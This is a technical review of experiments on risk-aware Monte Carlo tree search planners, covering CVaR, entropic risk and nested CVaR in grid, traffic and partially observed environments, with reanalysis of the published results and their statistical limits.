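In Risky Shortcut, the risk-neutral planners fell off the cliff in about 8 of every 200 episodes, while CATSO and PATSO never fell. A run that settled on the shortcut would almost certainly have recorded a fall in its 200 episodes, so none of the 50 runs of either planner settled on it. By the reasoning behind the rule of three, 50 runs without a fall are compatible with up to 5.8 per cent of runs choosing the shortcut, which would mean falls in about 0.23 per cent of episodes. The 200 episodes of a run all depend on the same search, so treating all 10,000 episodes as independent would give too low a limit, 0.03 per cent.

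In the maze, the risk-neutral planners met a severe outcome from the guard in 60 to 62 of 200 episodes, CATSO in an average of 1.32, and PATSO in none. CATSO's average more likely came from most runs meeting the guard in a few episodes than from a single run that always walked past it. Such a run would have raised the standard deviation of CATSO's CVaR to about 0.013, but the published value is 0.001.

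MaxUCT and PowerUCT, which also maximise the mean, did no better than UCT. Their largest apparent gain in CVaR was 1.25, in Risky Shortcut, with a standard error of about 1.6.

### Accurate values and unsafe behaviour

Results on the road network were mixed. CATSO had the smallest value gap, 1.43, but it had as many disasters as MaxUCT and slightly more than UCT, though the difference of 0.58 from UCT could be due to chance. Its CVaR was not clearly better than UCT's. PATSO's value gap was more than three times as large as CATSO's, but it had no disasters and its CVaR was about 3.5 better than UCT's. Trinh and colleagues write that both planners consistently improve the measures that depend on the tail. PATSO did so in all five environments, but on the road network CATSO improved only the value gap.

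A planner can estimate the root value well and still choose badly, because the root value is an average over all the actions there, weighted by visits, while the choice depends on which action has the highest estimate. Suppose two first moves have true tail values of −28 and −31, and a planner visits them equally often. If it estimates them at −30 and −29, its root value is −29.5, which is 1.5 from the best move's true value, but it picks the wrong move. If it estimates them at −31 and −35, its root value is −33, which is 5 off, but it picks the right move.

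In the other two environments where CATSO and PATSO differ in disasters, the planner with the smaller value gap again had more of them. In the Betting Game, PATSO had the smaller gap and four times as many bankruptcies as CATSO. In the maze, CATSO had the smaller gap and was the only one of the two to meet severe outcomes. Three cases don't establish a rule, but they show that a small value gap is not enough to call a planner safe.

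The value gaps of the risk-neutral planners also seem to measure something different from those of CATSO and PATSO. In Risky Treasure, UCT's estimate should be near the mean of the gamble, 194, which would give a gap of 2 − 194 = −192. The published gap is 12, the difference between the certain 2 and the −10 of a failed gamble, so it seems to measure how bad the chosen plan is. PATSO's gap of 5.06 in the road network can't measure that, because PATSO's plan was close to the best available. The value gap is therefore useful for comparing CATSO with PATSO, but not for comparing either with the baselines.

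### A puzzle in the Betting Game

Trinh and colleagues list q = 0.25 for this game, so the CVaR should average the worst 50 of 200 episodes. PowerUCT's CVaR was −16.00 in every run, which looks like the loss of the whole bankroll, but only about 23 episodes per 200 ended in bankruptcy. Either the other 27 or so lost almost everything without counting as bankrupt, or the CVaR was calculated with a smaller q. A q of 0.05 would average only the worst ten episodes, which would usually all be bankruptcies. It would also fit PATSO's CVaR of −13.71, since its 8.46 bankruptcies would account for about −13.5 of that.

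CATSO did best in this game, but its standard deviation of 5.63 is as large as its average loss. Some runs must have had a much worse tail than others, so the average is a poor predictor of how a single search would perform.

### What the experiment leaves open

The experiment has no risk-aware baseline. Adding one would take little computing time, since Trinh and colleagues report about three hours of tuning and two hours of evaluation on a single desktop processor.

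Without the mean returns, readers also cannot tell how much the safer behaviour worsened average performance. In the road network, travelling seven stretches of street lowers the return by 23.8 on average, and travelling seven lanes lowers it by 28. If the planners mostly chose between those two routes, PATSO improved the worst 5% of its trips by about 3.5 but made the average trip about 4 worse.

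CVaR scores aren't comparable across environments because the tuned q differs between them. The mismatch between nested planning and static scoring probably matters less, because the safe option scores better under both measures in every environment except possibly the Betting Game, where the odds are unknown.

The results don't seem to depend on a particular histogram size. When Trinh and colleagues varied the number of grid points in CATSO and the cap on stored values in PATSO, performance stayed fairly stable except with very small grids.

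### A comparison with risk-aware rivals

Rigter and colleagues included the competing methods that Trinh and colleagues left out. They ran their tree search in the 2021 versions of the betting game and the road network, where the planner has to learn the probabilities. The search used 100,000 simulations for the first move and 25,000 for each later one. They scored every method on 2,000 episodes and drew new probabilities for each episode.

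The table shows static CVaR of return, with standard errors in brackets. Each risk-aware method uses the same q as the score. The "average model" method replaces the unknown probabilities with their averages and then solves for CVaR.

| Method | Betting, q = 0.03 | Betting, q = 0.2 | Roads, q = 0.03 | Roads, q = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-aware tree search | 9.98 (0.02) | 20.09 (1.04) | 23.51 (0.17) | 27.76 (0.24) |
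| Near-exact reference | 10.00 (0) | 20.77 (1.02) | Too large | Too large |
| Average model | 0.00 (0) | 19.33 (0.99) | 20.65 (0.68) | 20.42 (0.44) |
| Trained CVaR policy | 2.90 (0.06) | 19.85 (0.97) | 23.92 (0.08) | 24.70 (0.39) |
| Risk-neutral tree search | 0.00 (0) | 17.07 (1.09) | 5.56 (0.60) | 21.46 (0.47) |

The risk-neutral search is the same planner with q set to 1, so the comparison isolates the effect of the risk level. The risk-aware setting has the better CVaR in all four columns. In the betting game at q = 0.2, though, its lead is 3.0 with a standard error of about 1.5, so the difference is barely distinguishable from noise even with 2,000 episodes.

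The tree search by Rigter and colleagues is consistent: it is best or close to best in every column of the table, while the trained policy and the average model each fail badly in at least one. The paper claims that the tree search significantly outperforms the baselines, but the table supports a weaker claim against the risk-aware ones. In three of the four columns, some risk-aware rival scores slightly higher, although only the trained policy's lead of 0.41 on the roads is larger than chance would readily explain. That policy was trained beforehand, so its standard error probably doesn't include variation between training runs.

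The average model's result of zero in the betting game shows how a planner can account for risk and still go bankrupt. The model assumes that the chance of winning a round is always 91 per cent, so a string of losses seems almost impossible. But a few episodes have much worse odds, and losses cluster in them.

Setting a planner to the q used for scoring isn't always best either. On the roads, the average model scored 26.11 at q = 0.2 when set to q = 0.03, but only 20.42 when set to q = 0.2, perhaps because the extra caution made up for errors in its model. The tree search still scored higher, at 27.76, and its lead over 26.11 is larger than chance would explain.

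This study also reports mean returns. In the betting game at q = 0.2, the risk-aware search averaged 46.84, which was 12.5 lower than the risk-neutral search's 59.36, but its tail return was 3.0 higher. On the roads, its mean return was 11.8 lower and its tail return 6.3 higher. At q = 0.03 on the roads, its mean return was 20.6 lower and its tail return 18.0 higher.

### Search with the entropic risk measure

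Santos, Silvestrin and colleagues (2026), in *Entropic Risk-Aware Monte Carlo Tree Search*, prove that a tree search using the entropic risk measure converges to the best achievable value. They also test it against other methods on illustrative problems, including a bin-packing task in which the number of states grows exponentially with episode length. They report that the search trades average performance for protection against bad outcomes, as intended.

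Santos and colleagues use the same search in their work on goals that depend on how often an agent visits each state, so the two papers are not independent evidence about the search. On a four-state problem with ordinary costs, its distribution of costs closely matched that of an exact solver at every caution level β they tried. They had no rival planner for the other tasks, where they compared only the search's own results at different values of β.

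They ran three grid tasks 128 times at each β. Lower costs are better.

| Task | β | Mean cost | Highest cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visit all cells evenly, some of which can trap the agent | 0.001 | 0.167 | 0.93 |
| | 1 | 0.177 | Below 0.93 |
| | 1,000 | 0.30 | 0.48 |
| Imitate a path through the same grid | 0.002 | 0.106 | 0.81 |
| | 1 | 0.109 | 0.65 |
| | 500 | 0.192 | 0.44 |
| Fetch two resources while avoiding enemies | 0.125 | 0.16 | 1 |
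| | 1 | 0.18 | 1 |
| | 8 | Median about 0.87 | Below 1 |

In the first two tasks, raising β from its lowest value to its highest roughly halves the maximum cost and nearly doubles the mean cost. The maximum comes from a single run out of 128, so its exact value means little, but it falls in both tasks.

In the imitation task, the cautious planner (β = 500) stays out of the difficult terrain for about the first 40 steps and enters it later. Santos and colleagues attribute this to discounting, which gives less weight to the losses from getting trapped near the end.

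The results from the fetching task are less reassuring. A cost of 1 means that an enemy defeated the agent. This never happened at β = 8, but in 82 per cent of runs the agent brought back either nothing or only the less important resource.

The planner with β = 8 may be too cautious even by its own objective. For a cost C, the entropic risk is (1/β) · ln E[exp(βC)]. The planner with β = 0.125 had a mean cost of 0.16, with most runs between 0.10 and 0.14. If the remaining runs were defeats, they made up about 5 per cent, and the entropic risk of that plan at β = 8 is about 0.62. The planner with β = 8 had costs of about 0.87 or more in half its runs, so its plan has an entropic risk of at least 0.78. On these figures, the plan found with β = 0.125 has the lower entropic risk even at β = 8, and the search with β = 8 failed to find it.

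Exploration may be the cause, because the search keeps the cost of every simulation that passed through an action, including those in which the agent ran into an enemy while exploring. At β = 8, a defeat has about 3,000 times the weight of a run with no cost, so a few early defeats can make an action look dangerous for a long time. The convergence proof in the entropic paper allows for such slow progress. Its error bound shrinks like 1/√n after n simulations, but contains the factor exp(2βR), where R is the largest possible size of a cost. With R = 1, that factor is about 1.3 at β = 0.125 and about 9 million at β = 8.

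### The hazard grid

Zhang and colleagues compared two new planners, CVaR-MCTS and W-MCTS, with ordinary MCTS in Grid-World-Hazard. They report that both new planners brought the CVaR of cost below the budget of 5 within 2,000 episodes and that ordinary MCTS never did. Over 1,000 trials, ordinary MCTS tended to follow the diagonal and often stepped on hazards, while the new planners went around them. The new planners also stayed within the budget in a larger share of episodes and had lower costs in the worst tenth.

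They show these results in curves and charts, without a table, so the size of the improvement is hard to state. They also give no reward or success rate for the grid. They conclude that the planners maintain performance while meeting the tail limit, but none of their four measures would show whether an agent avoided hazards by reaching the goal less often.

Two details make the experiment difficult to interpret. First, it is unclear why a planner that starts a new search before each move would improve over 2,000 episodes, unless it keeps its tree or its cost multiplier between episodes. The "episodes" may instead be simulations inside the search, in which case the early part of the curve shows exploration during the search rather than the moves the planner chose. Second, ordinary MCTS exceeds the budget only if its worst 10% of episodes average more than five hazard cells in at most 25 moves.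 That is a lot for a map with sparse hazards, and suggests that either the map had more hazards or the search was still exploring.

### Where the studies agree, and why their scores can't be pooled

In environments where the plan with the best average outcome has a bad tail, planners with a risk objective usually chose safer plans than risk-neutral planners did. The clearest exception is CATSO in the road network. In every study that also reports the average, the safer plans worsened it, often by more than they improved the tail. The agreement between studies is weaker evidence than it seems, because most of the environments were built to produce this result.

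The sizes of the improvements can't be combined into one figure because the studies set up and score their tests differently. On the road network, for example, Rigter and colleagues' best CVaR is 27.76, and Trinh and colleagues' is −28.24. The first includes a reward of 80 for arriving, so if the car always arrived, its worst fifth of trips took about 52 units of time on average. The second has no arrival reward and averages the worst twentieth of trips over at most seven stretches, with different costs and known probabilities. The two environments share a map and road names, but neither score indicates how the other planner would have done.

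| Study | What the tail score measures | Repetition | Risk-aware rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trinh and colleagues | Static CVaR of return, q from 0.05 to 0.25 | 50 runs of 200 episodes | None |
| Rigter and colleagues | Static CVaR of return, q = 0.03 and 0.2 | 2,000 episodes | Two or three |
| Santos and colleagues, grid tasks | Spread and highest cost | 128 runs | None |
| Zhang and colleagues, hazard grid | CVaR of cost, q = 0.1 | 1,000 trials for the map of visits | None |

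Rescaling doesn't solve the problem. Meta-analyses often divide each improvement by its standard deviation, but this is impossible in Risky Treasure, where the standard deviation between runs is zero. Rigter and colleagues' bracketed figures measure variation between episodes, not between runs as in Trinh and colleagues' table. Dividing by the distance to the best possible score would work only where that score is known, which excludes the 2021 road network and most of the entropic tasks.

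## What have comparisons in traffic and under partial observation found?

In the small environments, safer plans usually lowered the average return. Zhang and colleagues report a planner, W-MCTS, that seems to avoid this trade-off in traffic. On a simulated highway, it earned twice the reward of UCT and had a third of UCT's tail cost. Pariente and Indelman tested planners that can't observe their exact state and found that caution lowered the average return in some environments but not in others.

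### Seven algorithms in traffic

Zhang and colleagues ran seven algorithms 30 times each in four highway-env scenarios. They scaled the reward and cost at every step to between 0 and 1. The reward combines the car's speed, as a share of its maximum, with a score for staying in lane. The cost counts crashes and smaller faults. The table gives their highway results, and its last two columns are calculated from those results.

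| Algorithm | Reward | Average cost | Tail cost, q = 0.1 | Reward + average cost | Tail cost − average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| W-MCTS | 0.836 | 0.148 | 0.236 | 0.984 | 0.088 |
| CVaR-MCTS | 0.763 | 0.221 | 0.298 | 0.984 | 0.077 |
| Risk-Averse MCTS | 0.666 | 0.313 | 0.417 | 0.979 | 0.104 |
| C-MCTS | 0.535 | 0.448 | 0.563 | 0.983 | 0.115 |
| UCT | 0.414 | 0.573 | 0.695 | 0.987 | 0.122 |
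| TRPO-Lagrange | 0.342 | 0.651 | 0.739 | 0.993 | 0.088 |
| CPPO | 0.295 | 0.705 | 0.788 | 1.000 | 0.083 |

The differences are too large to be due to chance. W-MCTS leads CVaR-MCTS, the other new planner, by 0.073 in reward, with a standard error of about 0.011. The seven algorithms rank in the same order in the other three scenarios, where W-MCTS earns between 0.807 and 0.833 and UCT between 0.405 and 0.412.

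### One ranking on every measure

Reward and average cost add up to between 0.98 and 1.00 in all 28 rows of the full table, so either can be closely estimated from the other. The definitions don't require this, because a car that crawled along in its lane should have a low reward and almost no cost. None of the seven algorithms has such a result.

The scaling of the reward may be the reason. Zhang and colleagues write that they add the speed ratio and the lane score, with or without weighting them, and then clip the result to 1. If they added them without weights, a car that kept perfectly to its lane would earn the full reward at any speed. It would lose reward mainly by leaving the lane or crashing, which also add cost.

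The table shows no trade-off between reward and safety, since reward, average cost and tail cost rank the seven algorithms in the same order in every scenario. Convergence speed also follows that order among the algorithms that have a figure for it. Trinh and colleagues built a conflict between doing well on average and doing well in the tail into their environments. Zhang and colleagues don't describe doing this for traffic.

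The table doesn't show an effect specific to the tail either. On the highway, W-MCTS has a tail cost 0.459 lower than UCT's and an average cost 0.425 lower, so the fall in average cost accounts for about 93 per cent of the fall in tail cost. W-MCTS's lead over CVaR-MCTS is larger in average cost (0.073) than in tail cost (0.062), and the same is true in the other three scenarios. Zhang and colleagues attribute this lead to W-MCTS's allowance for uncertainty, but that should help most in the worst cases.

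The tail column adds little to the average and standard deviation of cost. For a normal distribution, CVaR of cost at q = 0.1 is the mean plus 1.755 standard deviations. This formula, applied to the published averages and standard deviations, comes within 0.01 of the published tail cost in all 28 rows. It need not hold when costs come from occasional crashes. If 10 per cent of episodes cost 1 and the rest cost nothing, the CVaR is 3 standard deviations above the mean, and if 2 per cent cost 1, it is about 1.3 above.

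Judging by their ± values, the tail estimates seem to come from very few numbers. For n values from a normal distribution, the standard error of the estimated CVaR at q = 0.1 is about 1.93 times the standard deviation divided by √n. With n = 30, this formula matches the published ± of the tail cost to within 0.005 in every row. The estimates may have been calculated from one cost per run or from about 30 episodes in each run, and in either case the worst tenth is three values. Zhang and colleagues don't say how many evaluation episodes they used.

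The four scenarios may not be independent confirmations. For each of the seven algorithms, the rewards on the highway and the racetrack differ by at most 0.003. Even if the two roads were equally hard, two independent sets of 30 runs would typically differ by about 0.01 by chance. One match this close could easily be chance, but seven out of seven would be very unlikely if the runs were independent. Shared random seeds might partly explain these matches.

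### Did any algorithm meet the cost budget?

Zhang and colleagues set a cost budget of 4 for 20 steps, or 0.2 per step. They don't say whether the tail cost in the table is a total for the episode or an average per step, and the two readings lead to opposite conclusions.

If it is a total, every algorithm is far below the budget of 4, including CPPO at 0.788. The budget then didn't restrict any of them, so the experiment didn't test whether a planner can keep to a limit.

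If the cost is an average per step, no algorithm met the budget of 0.2 in any scenario. W-MCTS came closest, with tail costs from 0.236 to 0.270. On the highway it exceeded the budget by 18 per cent, compared with 49 per cent for CVaR-MCTS. The safety guarantees that Zhang and colleagues prove wouldn't cover these results, because they apply only when the planner's own estimate of the tail cost is within the budget.

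The second reading, that the figures are per step, is more likely, because a total reward of 0.836 would be about 0.04 per step, too little for a car that earns reward for its speed at every step. But the curves that accompany the table plot the CVaR of cumulative cost, so the question isn't settled. Zhang and colleagues don't report a crash count, which would help. If the figures are per step, W-MCTS's average cost is about 3 per episode, which could come from three steps at the maximum cost or from many small departures from the lane.

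### Weak or unexplained baselines

TRPO-Lagrange and CPPO, the two trained policies, do worse than plain UCT on both reward and cost in all four scenarios. This is odd because both methods are meant to limit cost, which UCT ignores. Too little training might explain it. Zhang and colleagues refer readers to an appendix for experimental details, but it contains only proofs and a figure, and doesn't give the number of training steps, the network sizes, the tuning procedure or the number of simulations per move.

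Risk-Averse MCTS ranks third in every test. It may be the only other tree search compared that accounts for tail risk, but Zhang and colleagues don't say which algorithm it is.

The comparison also didn't include a test in a changed environment, so it provides no direct evidence of how robust W-MCTS is when its model is wrong. The table does show that, with this scoring and these settings, the two new planners drove better than the five baselines, but not whether risk control, a better search or weak baselines were responsible.

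### Nested CVaR with a hidden state

In a January 2026 study of nested CVaR, Pariente and Indelman compared the risk-neutral planners POMCPOW and PFT-DPW with versions that minimise nested CVaR at q = 0.1. In LaserTag, the planner uses noisy range sensors as it chases an opponent through a grid. In LightDark, it has to reach a goal, and the precision of its position readings depends on where it is. Each planner ran for 200 episodes. The scores below are nested CVaR of cost with 95 per cent intervals, and lower is better.

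| Planner | LaserTag | LightDark |
|---|---|---|
| POMCPOW, risk-neutral | 15.06 ± 0.40 | 25.73 ± 0.96 |
| POMCPOW, nested CVaR | 12.47 ± 0.46 | 16.72 ± 0.08 |
| PFT-DPW, risk-neutral | 26.04 ± 0.91 | 37.68 ± 1.68 |
| PFT-DPW, nested CVaR | 16.33 ± 0.61 | 18.52 ± 0.23 |

The nested versions reduce the score by 17 to 51 per cent, well above the noise. The choice of search algorithm matters about as much as whether the planner is risk-averse. In LaserTag, for example, risk-neutral POMCPOW has a lower nested CVaR than the version of PFT-DPW designed to minimise it.

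The score measures a milder tail than its label suggests. Pariente and Indelman estimate it by simulating five possible next beliefs at each step and looking three steps ahead. At q = 0.1, the CVaR of five values is the worst of them. For normally distributed values, the worst of five is on average about as bad as the CVaR at q = 0.3. An outcome with a probability of 10 per cent is missing from all five samples 59 per cent of the time, and a danger four steps away doesn't affect the score.

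Their error bound is too loose to make up for the small sample. With five beliefs, three steps and 95 per cent confidence, it allows the estimate to be too low by about 1,000 times the range of a one-step cost, but the sum of three such costs can vary by only three times that range.

This study gives no average cost, collision count or success rate, so it can't show how much caution reduced performance. But the nested planners did lower the quantity they were designed to lower, with both searches and in both environments.

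### CVaR of each step's cost

In September 2026, Pariente and Indelman published a larger comparison that fills most of these gaps. It adds the planners that apply CVaR only to each step's cost, called "step-CVaR" planners below. Its main score is the discounted sum of these step CVaRs.

Six planners ran for 500 episodes in each of four environments, with 200 particles, four seconds per step and q = 0.1. Lower values are better for the main score and for encounters with danger, and higher values are better for the two return measures.

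| Environment | Measure | PFT-DPW, neutral | PFT-DPW, nested | PFT-DPW, step-CVaR | POMCPOW, neutral | POMCPOW, nested | POMCPOW, step-CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LightDark | Main score | 777.7 | 250.5 | 144.8 | 820.3 | 58.6 | 87.9 |
| | Danger encounters | 2.16 | 0.97 | 0.61 | 2.28 | 0.31 | 0.45 |
| | Mean return | −96.1 | −49.1 | −30.1 | −104.1 | −21.1 | −23.3 |
| | Static CVaR | −463.4 | −290.5 | −186.1 | −451.9 | −76.6 | −86.2 |
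| PushPOMDP | Main score | 47.4 | 76.8 | 21.0 | 31.2 | 22.7 | 17.7 |
| | Danger encounters | 2.83 | 3.60 | 1.78 | 2.79 | 2.18 | 1.66 |
| | Mean return | −13.6 | −17.6 | −15.2 | −12.2 | −12.5 | −13.9 |
| | Static CVaR | −51.8 | −62.5 | −33.3 | −44.9 | −33.1 | −22.4 |
| | Goal reached | 68% | 59% | 27% | 64% | 71% | 33% |
| ContinuousLaserTag | Main score | 119.9 | 77.6 | 12.9 | 188.0 | 8.1 | 5.4 |
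| | Danger encounters | 2.38 | 1.59 | 0.14 | 4.03 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| | Mean return | −13.3 | −6.2 | −6.3 | −1.0 | −5.5 | −4.3 |
| | Static CVaR | −67.3 | −60.8 | −20.3 | −83.2 | −11.4 | −11.5 |
| PacMan | Main score | 57.3 | 57.5 | 39.5 | 95.6 | 43.4 | 37.7 |
| | Danger encounters | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.53 | 0.90 | 0.63 | 0.57 |
| | Mean return | −5.2 | −7.7 | −14.3 | −9.6 | −6.3 | −14.5 |
| | Static CVaR | −43.0 | −48.9 | −42.7 | −67.6 | −41.6 | −45.5 |

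Every planner reached the goal in all episodes of LightDark and ContinuousLaserTag, and PacMan has no goal. In all four environments, the step-CVaR planners had better main scores and fewer danger encounters than their risk-neutral counterparts.

The main score favours these planners because they minimise it and because it is calculated from each planner's own belief. Pariente and Indelman show that the true states alone do not determine the score but do put limits on it. In practice, the upper limit is far too loose to be useful. With 500 episodes of LightDark, its allowance for sampling error is at least 6,400 (calculated from their formula), while the scores range from 59 to 820. Reducing that allowance to 50 would take about 8 million episodes.

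The static CVaR is probably a better check than its definition implies. It too is defined with costs averaged over the belief, but the returns seem to include the actual penalties of 400. An obstacle in LightDark costs 40 on average and the risk-neutral planners hit about two per episode, so averaged costs would not easily explain a worst tenth of around −460.

### What the step CVaR changes

ContinuousLaserTag gives the clearest evidence that planning with a risk measure can avoid dangers that planning for the average return doesn't, because its dangerous areas have an average effect of zero. Risk-neutral POMCPOW spent about four steps per episode in them, and the step-CVaR version spent almost none. The static CVaR rose from −83.2 to −11.5. The mean return fell by 3.3 (± about 3.5), so the true loss may have been close to zero.

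As in the two-route example, a risk-neutral planner with a tenfold penalty might have achieved much the same. In LightDark, an obstacle costs 400 with probability 0.1. Suppose a share f of the particles lies on one and each particle draws its own penalty. About 0.1f of all the particles then pay 400, for an average cost of 40f. This group is never larger than a tenth of the particles, so the CVaR at q = 0.1 includes all of it:

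0.1f × 400 / 0.1 = 400f

If the other costs of the step are about equal for all particles, the CVaR raises the cost of the obstacle tenfold, however uncertain the robot is about its position. The same is true in PushPOMDP, which also has a penalty with probability 0.1. In PacMan, where a ghost collision costs 100 with probability 0.2, the increase is tenfold until half the particles are in a collision.

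Some of the method's benefit must come from the randomness of the penalty, because even a robot that was certain it was on an obstacle would count the cost as 400 instead of 40. This also complicates Pariente and Indelman's account of why the method works, since they present it as a way to deal with uncertainty about the current state.

In LightDark, the risk-neutral planners do badly on their own objective, mean return. PFT-DPW has a mean return of −96.1, while its step-CVaR version reaches −30.1. Pariente and Indelman conclude that avoiding danger also improves expected performance here. That is true of the plans, but a planner that successfully maximised the mean couldn't be 66 behind, so the risk-neutral search failed to find an available plan with a higher mean return.

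Tuning may have contributed. Pariente and Indelman tuned every planner, including the risk-neutral ones, to minimise the main score. But when they ran the step-CVaR planner at q = 1, where it becomes risk-neutral, its average cost in LightDark was 109.9, close to the 107.3 of ordinary PFT-DPW in the same test. At q = 0.1 it averaged about 30 in the main experiment. So the stronger aversion to obstacles improved the search itself, perhaps because both planners looked only two steps ahead, and a cost of 400 is easier to detect in such a short search than one of 40.

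Tests at other settings also favour the step-CVaR planner, but the size of its advantage varies. In ContinuousLaserTag, its main score stayed at about 20 at every q tested up to 0.5, while the risk-neutral planner's rose to 167.1 at q = 0.01. In LightDark with 200 particles, the step-CVaR planner scored 144.8 and the risk-neutral one 777.7, a factor of about five. With 100 particles, the scores were 498.0 and 912.6, a factor of less than two. The theory behind the method would require about 9,000 particles over 50 steps even under favourable assumptions (again calculated from the published formula), and Pariente and Indelman acknowledge that 200 is too few to meet it.

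### Safer planners that didn't finish the task

In PushPOMDP, the route to the goal passes close to an obstacle. The step-CVaR planners had roughly 40 per cent fewer collisions than the risk-neutral ones, but they reached the goal in only 27 and 33 per cent of episodes, compared with 59 to 71 per cent for the other four planners.

Adding up the CVaR of each step makes a long stretch near an obstacle look very risky. Suppose the push takes ten steps, each with an independent 2 per cent chance of a collision with a cost of 50. The average cost is 1 per step, or 10 in total. The CVaR at q = 0.1 is 10 per step, which adds up to 100. The static CVaR of the whole push is only about 59, because bad luck at every step of an episode is unlikely. A planner that adds up the steps may abandon a push that a planner using static CVaR would finish.

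The missed goals don't show in the main score, where both step-CVaR planners have the best results in the environment. They barely show in the mean return either. For POMCPOW, the step-CVaR version's mean is only 1.7 lower than the risk-neutral version's, because fewer collisions partly offset the missed goals. Without the goal rate, readers would see a much safer planner with a slightly lower return.

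Pariente and Indelman call this the expected behaviour of the objective. They attribute it to the choice of q, not to a failure of the planner, and say a larger q would allow more collisions in exchange for more completed pushes. That seems likely, but they varied q only in LightDark and ContinuousLaserTag.

In their results, POMCPOW with nested CVaR was a better compromise at the same q. It reached the goal in 71 per cent of episodes and had 2.18 collisions per episode, compared with 64 per cent and 2.79 for risk-neutral POMCPOW. Its mean return was about the same (−12.5, compared with −12.2), and its static CVaR was better by 11.8. It had about half a collision more per episode than the step-CVaR version, but finished the task more than twice as often.

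In PacMan, the step-CVaR version of PFT-DPW met ghosts less often, but its mean return was 9.1 lower and its static CVaR only 0.3 better. With POMCPOW, the mean fell by 4.9 and the static CVaR rose by 22.1. Pariente and Indelman describe the PacMan results as a slightly worse average in exchange for a substantially better tail, which fits POMCPOW but not PFT-DPW.

### Where nested CVaR won

In Pariente and Indelman's table, POMCPOW with nested CVaR has the best static CVaR in LightDark, ContinuousLaserTag and PacMan, and the step-CVaR version of POMCPOW is best only in PushPOMDP. The leads in ContinuousLaserTag (0.1) and PacMan (1.1) are too small to mean much, particularly as they left out the intervals for this measure because of its high variance. These results contradict their statement that the step-CVaR planners have the best static CVaR in all four environments, although it does hold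 among the three versions of PFT-DPW.

In LightDark, nested CVaR also did best on the step-CVaR planners' own measure. With POMCPOW, it had a main score of 58.6 against 87.9 and fewer obstacle hits, and both differences are larger than the published intervals can explain. Pariente and Indelman say that nested CVaR needs tuning for each environment to do this well, but they tuned all six planners this way, so the tuning doesn't set nested CVaR apart in their experiment.

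Luck in tuning could also explain the difference between the two versions. Each planner had 50 tuning trials of ten episodes each. The published interval for the nested version implies that a single episode's score has a standard deviation of about 75, so a ten-episode average has a standard error of about 24, which is close to the difference of 29 between the versions. Tuning this noisy could easily have picked a better setting for one version than for the other, and running 500 evaluation episodes afterwards doesn't correct for that.

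Nested CVaR was also much less reliable with PFT-DPW. In PushPOMDP, it did worse than risk-neutral PFT-DPW on every measure in the table, with 3.60 collisions per episode against 2.83. In PacMan, it was no better on the main score or on ghost collisions. PFT-DPW updates a whole set of particles at every node, so in four seconds it may build too small a tree to estimate nested CVaR well. The step-CVaR versions avoid this problem because they compute CVaR from the 200 particles already in each belief. They improved the main score with both searches in all four environments.
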